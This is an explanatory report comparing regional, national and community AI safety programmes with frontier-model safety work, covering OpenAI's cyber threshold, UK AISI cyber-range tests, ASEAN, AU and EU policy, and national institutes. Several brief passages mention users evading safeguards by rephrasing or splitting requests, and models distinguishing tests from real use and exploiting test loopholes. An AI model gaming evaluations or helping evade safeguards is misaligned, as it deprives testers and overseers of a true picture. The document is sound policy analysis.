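# AI safety programmes run by regional bodies, national governments and communities, and how they differ from frontier-model safety work

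## Two kinds of work called AI safety

The term "AI safety" is used for two rather different kinds of work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, and people in the field disagree about whether it should cover both. Frontier-model safety work consists of research, testing and rules meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. Such harm could come from a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or from people losing control of the model itself. AI companies and a few government institutes do much of this work. Public and community programmes are run by regional bodies, national and city governments, and community organisations. Many of them deal with harm from systems already in use, such as hiring tools that discriminate, phone scams that use cloned voices, and chatbots that give wrong medical advice in languages their makers hardly tested.

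### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained core of an AI product, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A *deployed system* is an AI system in use, including its data, its operators and the people it affects. When a housing office puts a chatbot on its website, the model writes the answers. The deployed system also includes the office's documents, the staff who update them and the tenants who act on the answers. The same model can be harmless in one system and seriously harmful in another. For example, a model that gets one date in fifty wrong is a nuisance on a quiz site, but it could cause a tenant to miss an eviction hearing.

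A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) at a given time. GPT-6.2 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, is an example from late 2026. A model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones exist.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model or system can do, or of how it behaves. A tester might give a model a fixed set of 500 legal questions and count the right answers. In *red teaming*, people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the faults. A pharmacist might try to get a health chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. An *audit* examines a particular system against a stated standard, using its records, its outputs or the experience of those affected. An inspector might check a year of a bank's automated loan decisions against equal-treatment law. Testers can evaluate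 a model before its release, but auditors can usually examine a system's decisions only after it has begun to affect people.

### How frontier-model safety work proceeds

The details vary between companies, but the work mostly follows four steps. Someone names a severe harm precisely enough to test for it. Testers measure whether a model could contribute to that harm. They compare the result with a threshold the developer set beforehand. If the model reaches the threshold, or if nobody can show that it falls short, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that 12 companies published or updated such plans in 2025. Most of this work is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

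OpenAI went through all four steps in the summer of 2026 over the risk of an AI-run attack on well-defended computer systems. OpenAI (2026) defines the threshold, which it calls "Critical", in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August the company announced that, after early tests of a coming model, Astra, it could not rule that level out. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself.

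After more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that selected organisations got the model first and paying customers were to follow within days, while only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

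In August, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof that the danger was real. Developers had done the same with biology in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This approach is cautious, but crossing the "Critical" threshold only changed the terms of Astra's release, which came 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the model had reached it, so an outside test is worth having.

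### The British test of December 2026

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It is an AI safety institute, meaning a government-backed body that tests AI models, researches their risks or advises on standards, usually without power to regulate. AISI reports that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a whole attack without touching real machines. An early one, "The Last Ones", imitated a small, weakly defended company network. It had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

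On 1 December AISI published the results from its most difficult range so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. Earlier ranges contained a chain of weaknesses for the model to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted no way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness they had not intended. AISI gave three OpenAI models an objective and no further guidance, which is close to the second half of OpenAI's definition of "Critical".

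GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the medians were 15.4 hours and $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved the range in all 12 of its runs, though the five hours in the headline are well below the median.

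AISI ran the test without the models' cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026), therefore warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use with the safeguards on. Removing the safeguards makes sense for the second of the four steps, in which testers want to know what a model can do and a refusal would hide the answer. Testers need separate tests to find out how well the safeguards work because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, users can still sometimes get harmful output from protected models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller parts.

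Zorz, citing the technical report, lists several ways the network was easier to attack than a real one. Automatic protection software ran on the machines, but no security team watched them and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services.

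The test may also have understated the models' abilities. Better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on this range, so the gaps in the defences cannot alone explain the other two models' success. The test is strong evidence that frontier models became much better at attacking networks on their own between April and December 2026, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if someone used the public version of either model to attack a particular hospital or bank.

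### Harm without a capable model

Suppose a town council pays housing benefit to 20,000 people, of whom 100 are cheating, and buys a screening tool to find them. The tool is a small statistical model with a dozen inputs, and it can't write text or break into a network. It flags 1,000 people, including 60 of the 100 who are cheating. It therefore classifies about 95 per cent of claimants correctly, and the supplier advertises that figure. The council stops paying everyone flagged until a caseworker has checked their file, so 940 honest people go without their rent money. Many of them are seasonal workers, because the tool was trained on past investigations, which mostly targeted people with irregular pay. The caseworkers are busy and tend to trust the score, and the appeal form is only in English.

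This case is invented, but nothing in it requires advanced technology. The four steps of frontier-model safety work would miss it, because a test for dangerous capabilities would find none. An auditor could find out who is on the list, how long their payments stopped, how many appealed and how many won. The council could fix some of the problems without changing the model, for example by checking the file before it stops payments or by translating the form.

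Pre-release tests of frontier models have a similar limitation. Their results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". This is partly because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

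### One list of risks

The two kinds of work overlap in subject matter. Neither weapons and hacking nor falsehood and unfairness belongs to only one of them. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which arise when highly capable AI spreads widely through society and the economy. Everyday harms from deployed systems fit into the same three groups.

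| Risk group | Contents in the 2026 edition | An everyday case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent; manipulation of beliefs; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | A fake recording of a candidate in the week before an election |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output, such as invented facts and misleading advice; loss of control | A screening tool that wrongly stops payments to seasonal workers |
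| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; effects on people's ability to make informed choices | A caseworker who approves whatever the tool suggests |

Misinformation counts as malicious use when a person spreads it deliberately and as a malfunction when a chatbot makes it up. Discrimination fits best under malfunctions, since a discriminatory tool fails one group of people more often than others.

However, the 2026 edition no longer treats bias as a subject. The 2025 edition also covered privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the science there is least developed and policymakers most need help with it. They intend their survey to complement work on the broader concerns, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. They were choosing where to spend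 effort, and the omitted subjects would still fit within the three groups.

The two kinds of work therefore differ in emphasis and, as a result, in method. Frontier-model safety work gives most weight to harms that could be very severe, though Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for some of these still consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Public and community programmes more often start from harm that somebody has already suffered. AISI removed the real users, defenders and safeguards to isolate what the models could do. An investigation of the council's tool would have to include the users, staff and paperwork, because much of the damage happened there.

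Both emphases were present when governments first took up the subject together, at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In their declaration, the governments drew attention to frontier risks such as misuse and loss of control, and also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. They asked for the scientific survey that became the *International AI Safety Report*. *AI Safety Institutes*, an undated essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recounts that by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, several countries had founded institutes like Britain's, and that ten countries and the European Union announced a network to share findings. Paris followed in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026, whose title no longer included the word "safety". In a foreword to the 2026 survey, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw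 endorsed testing models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Vaishnaw added that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential.

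## How regional bodies coordinate AI safety

Few governments could build a testing institute like Britain's on their own, so many also work on AI safety through a regional body, an organisation of neighbouring states. Its power depends on what its members have granted it. It can agree principles, which members may follow or ignore. It can pool expertise, so that a government with few AI specialists can consult a neighbour with more. It can share tests, so that each country does not have to design its own, though somebody still has to pay for the staff and computers. It can also make binding law if its members have agreed to be bound.

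The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union (AU) and the European Union (EU) have all addressed AI safety in official documents, but only the EU has passed binding law on it.

### ASEAN's guides and safety network

ASEAN has eleven members, ranging from Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, to Laos and Timor-Leste. It works by consensus, and its first step on AI was to adopt the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The guide is a voluntary handbook for organisations that build or use AI. It contains seven principles, including fairness, security and accountability, and practical advice. For example, an organisation should consider how likely and how severe a mistake would be before it decides how much a person should be involved in each decision. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, called the guide a "baseline standard"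 in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (2025).

In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers approved an expanded guide for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The guide covers risks such as deepfakes, invented facts and bias learned from training data. The ministers also approved the *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap* (ASEAN, 2025), a plan for the years to 2030. The roadmap treats fairness and inclusion as a separate subject, alongside skills, public participation and risk monitoring.

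The ministers also considered the idea of a permanent safety network at the same meeting. According to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement by the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, the ministers endorsed the network, and Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. ASEAN adopted the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The network's short name is AI SAFE.

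CADE, a project that helps civil society organisations take part in digital policy, describes the declaration in *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The network is to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. It will support two existing bodies, a meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance. Participation is voluntary, and the network's recommendations will not bind governments.

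If a chatbot used across the region gave dangerous medical advice in Khmer, Cambodia could warn the other ten members through the network, and a laboratory in Singapore might help find the cause. But the network could not make the company fix or withdraw the chatbot. Each government would have to do that under its own law, if it had one that applied.

In the passages that CADE quotes, the governments name civil society, with industry and academia, among the groups that should collaborate with the network, but they don't give it a seat, a vote or a right to have a complaint investigated. CADE's conclusion that such organisations are an integral part of the scheme is therefore rather generous. Their role will depend largely on the operating rules, which the declaration left to ministers along with the question of who would pay.

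The network has also taken longer to set up than its supporters expected. In August 2025, The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected start. In January 2026, the digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Malaysia's minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported. The network still did not formally exist on 18 July, when Kao promised in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) that ASEAN would establish it "within this year". As of early December, neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have announced that this has happened.

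Nor has ASEAN yet agreed on a common way to test AI. When the digital ministers met in January they adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), and it contains no regional testing framework. The ministers agreed to harmonise policy, to strengthen "collective safety efforts" under the working group, and to set up sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies can try out new products under a regulator's eye. A sandbox could produce useful tests, but the ministers did not specify any tests, standards or laboratories. (ASEAN's work against telephone and online scams continues separately, under its own guide.)

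ASEAN can make binding agreements when its members want them. In November 2026 they signed a digital economy agreement that covers cooperation on AI, among other subjects, and that Kao had described as legally binding. Singapore's deputy prime minister said it took several years to negotiate and reflects the members' different states of readiness (CNA, *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact*, 2026). The members could in principle have given the safety network a similar legal basis, but they made it voluntary, which let them agree on a declaration quickly and left the hard questions for later.

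### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, published its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in 2024. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examines the strategy's provisions on safety. The eleventh of the strategy's 15 areas for action is adopting technical standards to keep AI systems safe and secure. Under that heading, the AU asks governments to develop flexible regulation for advanced AI systems. It also plans a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and a group of experts to assess how AI affects peace and security on the continent. The AU has since appointed the experts.

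The African Union (AU) AI strategy does not bind member states. Segun and colleagues welcome it but note that its success depends on governments turning it into policies and enforceable rules. They also find little in it about technical measures, such as systems for detecting misinformation, even though the AU recognises disinformation as a risk.

A treaty would be stronger than a non-binding strategy, but it could take a long time. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, and it came into force only in 2023, once 15 states had ratified it. Frontier models change a great deal in nine years. Governments can begin to use a non-binding strategy at once, and they already have some law to build on. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

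### An African agenda for AI safety

Twenty-five researchers and practitioners, most at African institutions, wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They sort risks into the same three groups as the *International AI Safety Report* but list different risks in each. Their malicious-use risks include police use of facial recognition in Uganda, fraudsters in Ghana who impersonate relatives to obtain mobile money, and the power that foreign companies gain by supplying a country's data centres. Malfunctions include errors by models trained mostly on European and American data. Systemic risks include the loss of call-centre work, which Kenya and Ghana have tried to attract, as well as water use and electronic waste.

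The list is broad, but the evidence behind it is uneven. The paper cites only a BBC article for its claim that AI-altered audio inflamed ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election. That article was published a month before the vote, and its headline is about academic qualifications. The paper calls one example of biased lending in South Africa anecdotal. Its account of computing power has firmer support. Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult for African groups to run the large automated evaluations that many safety institutes carry out. The continent could therefore depend heavily on frontier models without being able to check them itself.

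The paper measures what governments have done using the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, a survey of 138 countries. The index covers three kinds of evidence of work on "safety, accuracy and reliability": government frameworks, government actions, and initiatives by groups outside government. Of the 41 African states in the survey, 11 (26.8 per cent) had at least one kind, and only Kenya had all three.

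That figure is based on a low bar, since any one kind of evidence was enough. Part of Kenya's evidence was a passage in a government plan about the need for a future AI strategy. But researchers gathered the data between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure leaves out later developments such as the AU strategy and the AI policy framework that South Africa published for comment in 2024. It describes Africa at about the time of the Bletchley summit and gives little information about 2026.

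A newer edition came out in July 2026, with data from November 2023 to September 2025. The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank behind the index, announced it in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The 39 African countries in the new edition scored 22 out of 100 on average, the lowest of any region and 13 points below the world average. Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco were the only countries above that average. Researchers found 170 cases in which an African country had a policy covering one of the index's subjects, but only 21 per cent of those policies were legally enforceable.

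These scores cover labour, inclusion and public services as well as safety, and the announcement gives no new figure to replace the 11 out of 41. It is unclear whether more African governments now work on AI safety in particular, though they have probably written more about AI in general. Across the Global South, countries' policies covered an average of 4.7 of the index's subjects, up from 2.5 in the previous edition. African countries were carrying out about 66 per cent of their policies on labour and skills, but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability.

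### The five-point plan and its results

Segun and colleagues end with five proposals for governments, funders and universities:

1. Ground AI policy in human rights, with legal safeguards for the people most exposed to harm and a say for the communities affected.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
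3. Teach the public about AI through schools, free courses and media campaigns.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The fifth proposal builds on the conference that the AU had already planned. The forum would publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps in governance, draft model regulations, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 states. Collective bargaining may be a regional body's most useful contribution here, because a company can ignore one small country's request for better safeguards but would find a request from a whole continent harder to refuse.

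The second proposal has made the most visible progress. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The hub studies whether AI systems work reliably and how to protect them from attack. In one of its main projects, researchers and community organisations are working together to build a register of the harms that AI does to women and girls, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). This is valuable work that a test of model capabilities would not cover. But the hub is a university laboratory and lacks the official standing of the continental institute in the plan.

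The African hub's money comes from abroad. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) names Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign Office as supporters. The Global Center on AI Governance publishes the index, its staff led the paper that used the index to argue for an institute, and it now helps to run the hub. This overlap is a reason to want figures from another source as well, though it doesn't make the index wrong.

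On public education, the Global Center on AI Governance launched a free online course that drew more than 1,000 people. The need is much greater, since about two-thirds of the 3,095 South Africans it surveyed had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. In February 2026 the center also helped to found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of 15 organisations from several continents that plans community-led assessments. Its members include the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The network could contribute to the fourth proposal, though it is not itself an early warning system.

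The AU has also acted, mostly through statements and agreements. Its Peace and Security Council adopted a communique on AI on 16 April 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies as an AI governance measure. CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity* (2026) reports that the AU's executive had signed a memorandum of understanding with Google on AI and digital skills two months earlier, which both sides tied to the continental strategy. The agreement may well bring training that governments could not pay for themselves, but it also creates the kind of dependence that Segun and colleagues warn about, on a company that the proposed forum would have to bargain with.

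### The European Union's two tracks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law in all 27 member states and also applies to foreign companies that sell there. It covers both kinds of work called AI safety. Most of the Act sorts AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as reading people's emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. It sets strict conditions for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits.

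The hypothetical council that stopped housing benefit for 940 honest people would very probably be making a high-risk use of AI. The supplier of its screening tool would have to examine the training data for likely bias, which might have revealed that past investigations mostly targeted people with irregular pay. The supplier would also have to document the tool, make it keep logs, and design it so that a caseworker could understand a score and overrule it. The council would have to assess the effect on claimants' rights before first using the tool, and assign trained staff to oversee it. A claimant who lost money could ask what part the tool had played in the decision. These duties would apply even if the tool's model were very simple.

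Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever customers do with the models. They must give technical information to companies that build on a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of what the Act calls "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. The developer must evaluate the model, including by red teaming, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

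"Systemic risk" has a broad legal definition that includes harm to fundamental rights. The code of practice that most large developers use to show compliance is more specific and requires them to examine four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people. This part of European law therefore requires work similar to what OpenAI did on Astra, but a regulator can now check the results and fine the developer.

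Both sets of duties apply when a firm builds a high-risk product on a frontier model. If the product is a tool for ranking job applicants, the model's developer answers to the Commission's AI Office for the model, and the firm answers to a national authority for the tool. The firm also needs the developer's technical information to do its own checks. Without it, the firm might find that the tool ranks older applicants lower but be unable to tell whether the model or its own software is the cause.

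The EU's 2024 AI Act gave companies more time to comply with its rules for high-risk systems than with its other rules. In 2026 the EU negotiated amendments that delayed the high-risk rules further, after the Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date under the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| The original bans | 2 February 2025 | No change |
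| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act's rules for frontier models are in force, with one exception. Developers that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's new protections against more familiar harms, such as unfair treatment by a hiring or benefits tool, have been delayed and will not apply for another year. People can already challenge some automated decisions under older European laws on data protection and discrimination.

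### Force, money, staff and harms

| | ASEAN | African Union | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guides and a voluntary network | A strategy that members may choose to carry out | Binding law with fines |
| Money | The declaration left the network's funding to ministers | Canada and Britain fund the main research hub, which is outside the AU | EU and national budgets |
| Staff | A secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur | An expert advisory group | An AI Office with more than 125 staff, plus national authorities |
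| Main harms named | Misinformation, fraud and harms that cross borders | Inequality, disinformation and threats to peace and security | Discrimination and unsafe products; weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |

Legal force matters most when a company or government does not want to cooperate. The EU can fine a developer that breaks its rules for general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while ASEAN and the AU can only try to persuade. Binding law also has to be enforced, and many EU countries were late in naming the authorities that are to supervise high-risk uses. The same law may therefore protect a job applicant much better in one member state than in another.

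Some of the benefit of European law probably reaches other regions. A developer that evaluates a model and strengthens its safeguards to satisfy the AI Office will often sell the same model in Lagos and Manila. The rules on high-risk uses help other regions less, because they depend on local employers or councils to do their own checks and on a local authority to hear complaints. To deal with harms from these uses, African and Southeast Asian governments need their own institutions, and a regional body can help with template laws, training and shared tests.

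Regional bodies are weaker still where a government itself causes the harm, because their members are governments. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, researchers for the new edition of the index found credible signs that governments had misused AI in 35 countries, about a quarter of those surveyed. They also recorded "unacceptable-risk" AI in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of safety evidence in the first edition, so official attention to AI safety has not prevented misuse there. The risks CADE lists from the ASEAN declaration do not include state surveillance. European law does restrict some government uses, including live facial recognition by the police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes. Elsewhere, people often cannot find out that an agency uses AI on them, because only 18 per cent of the countries in the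 index require public bodies to disclose the systems they use.

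## What national AI safety institutes cover

A regional body can share only the expertise its members have, and many governments now keep that expertise in a national AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Later institutes have similar names but do quite different work. Britain's institute tests whether frontier models can break into computer networks, while India's safety programme pays researchers to look for gender bias in language models that advise farmers.

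Both kinds of work fit the British government's definition of AI safety. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, gives that definition as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. No single institute could study everything this covers, so each has had to choose what to study.

### How an institute ends up studying one harm and not another

Suppose a bank's chatbot invents investment returns when older customers ask about their pensions. A national AI safety institute could test how often the model does this, research why it happens and how to prevent it, or write a standard for how banks should check chatbots before customers use them. It could also advise the financial regulator, which can fine the bank.

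Whether the institute does any of this depends first on its remit, and then on its budget. An institute responsible for national security and crime would probably pass over the chatbot, because no attack is involved. Britain needed specialists from several organisations to build and review the simulated network for its December 2026 test. An institute with a few staff is more likely to publish a guide or pay a university to do research.

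The other limit on institutes is access to models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but testing a closed one requires the developer's agreement, especially if the testers want a version without its safeguards. The Brussels think tank CFG interviewed institute staff and other researchers in 2024 for *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. Some AI companies told CFG, anecdotally, that they had chosen to work with the British institute because its work was the best. Good testers therefore tend to get more access, though companies still decide whether to grant it.

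An agreement with an AI company is also of little use for studying discrimination by an employer or a benefits office, because the evidence is in that organisation's own records, which the AI company doesn't have. An institute that gets its access mainly from AI companies will therefore tend to study harms that can be found by testing a model alone. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* cites researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who consider the current tests particularly unsuitable for measuring effects on minority communities. The researchers also warn that small changes to a product can make earlier results irrelevant.

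### Britain drops "safety" from the name

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named the risks of concern as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry, and closer work with defence scientists. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

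The government kept harms that involve crime or national security in the new remit and left out unfair treatment by an otherwise lawful system. The remit covers a criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner, for example, but not a council whose software wrongly stops a pensioner's housing benefit. This was not simply a choice of future harms over present ones, because the remit includes fraud and sexual abuse images, which are already common.

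The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave fuller reasons ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the change matched what the public expects of such an organisation, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He said other programmes in the department would deal with bias, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system is safe and works as claimed. Loss of control remained a concern, since Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people misusing them.

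Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, quoted by Kore and Dhawan, objected that the institute's new scope explicitly excluded any attention to bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared that "a whole range of harms to people and society" would go unaddressed. The UK institute also changed its website, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removing mentions of unequal outcomes. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the closer ties with defence, warning in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them in national security could be dangerous.

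The government replied that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is largely true of its tests, which had concentrated on severe risks. The institute also kept studying some social questions. In December 2025, its researchers and their university partners published a study in *Science*, with almost 77,000 participants, of how AI chatbots change people's political opinions. But if the institute had never done much on bias, it matters whether anyone else in government was working on it on a similar scale. The government had launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 with up to £400,000, while the institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million.

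Kyle's division of labour ended in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that was supposed to handle bias. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and misinformation and online safety to the culture department. It doesn't mention the work on bias in AI, which may well continue, but it is no longer clear which department is responsible for it. Two months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) put equality and non-discrimination first among the key risks that AI poses to human rights. The committee, made up of members of both houses of parliament, also found gaps in the existing protections.

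### More money and the same voluntary access

Meanwhile the institute has become more important. The old department's spending plans, published by DSIT, gave it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised another £120 million for testing and technical standards, without specifying a period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs.

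The institute has also shifted its focus further towards loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was testing the latest models and working out with the National Cyber Security Centre how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. On 30 November the institute published a letter to Burnham about the growing risks. It wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the same day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting,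 and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The British institute still cannot require a company to do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. It also doesn't ensure that companies disclose incidents, or that anything happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of any legal power to see models, check safety claims independently or stop a release. Another is poor means of redress, which matters as much to the pensioner with the missing housing benefit as to the victim of a cyberattack.

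One argument for keeping the current system is that companies may be more open with scientists than with a regulator. CFG raised this concern about the European Union's AI Office, which has to win developers' trust while enforcing the law against them. The concern is fair, but the argument is weakest in the cases that matter most, because a company with an embarrassing test result has the best reason to withhold a model and is free to do so under a voluntary system. The British government has not settled the matter. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that it would legislate wherever necessary, but around the same time declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Breese describes British lawmakers as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI is already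 causing.

### The American centre and its changing names

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department that had long written technical standards for industry. CFG's survey lists deepfake detection, model security and best practice among the institute's early research subjects. The institute's budget for 2024/25 was $10 million, a small amount for a country with most of the leading AI companies.

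On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The renamed body stayed within NIST and became the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, according to a presentation by NIST (2025). Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for harmful foreign influence exerted through the AI systems of America's adversaries.

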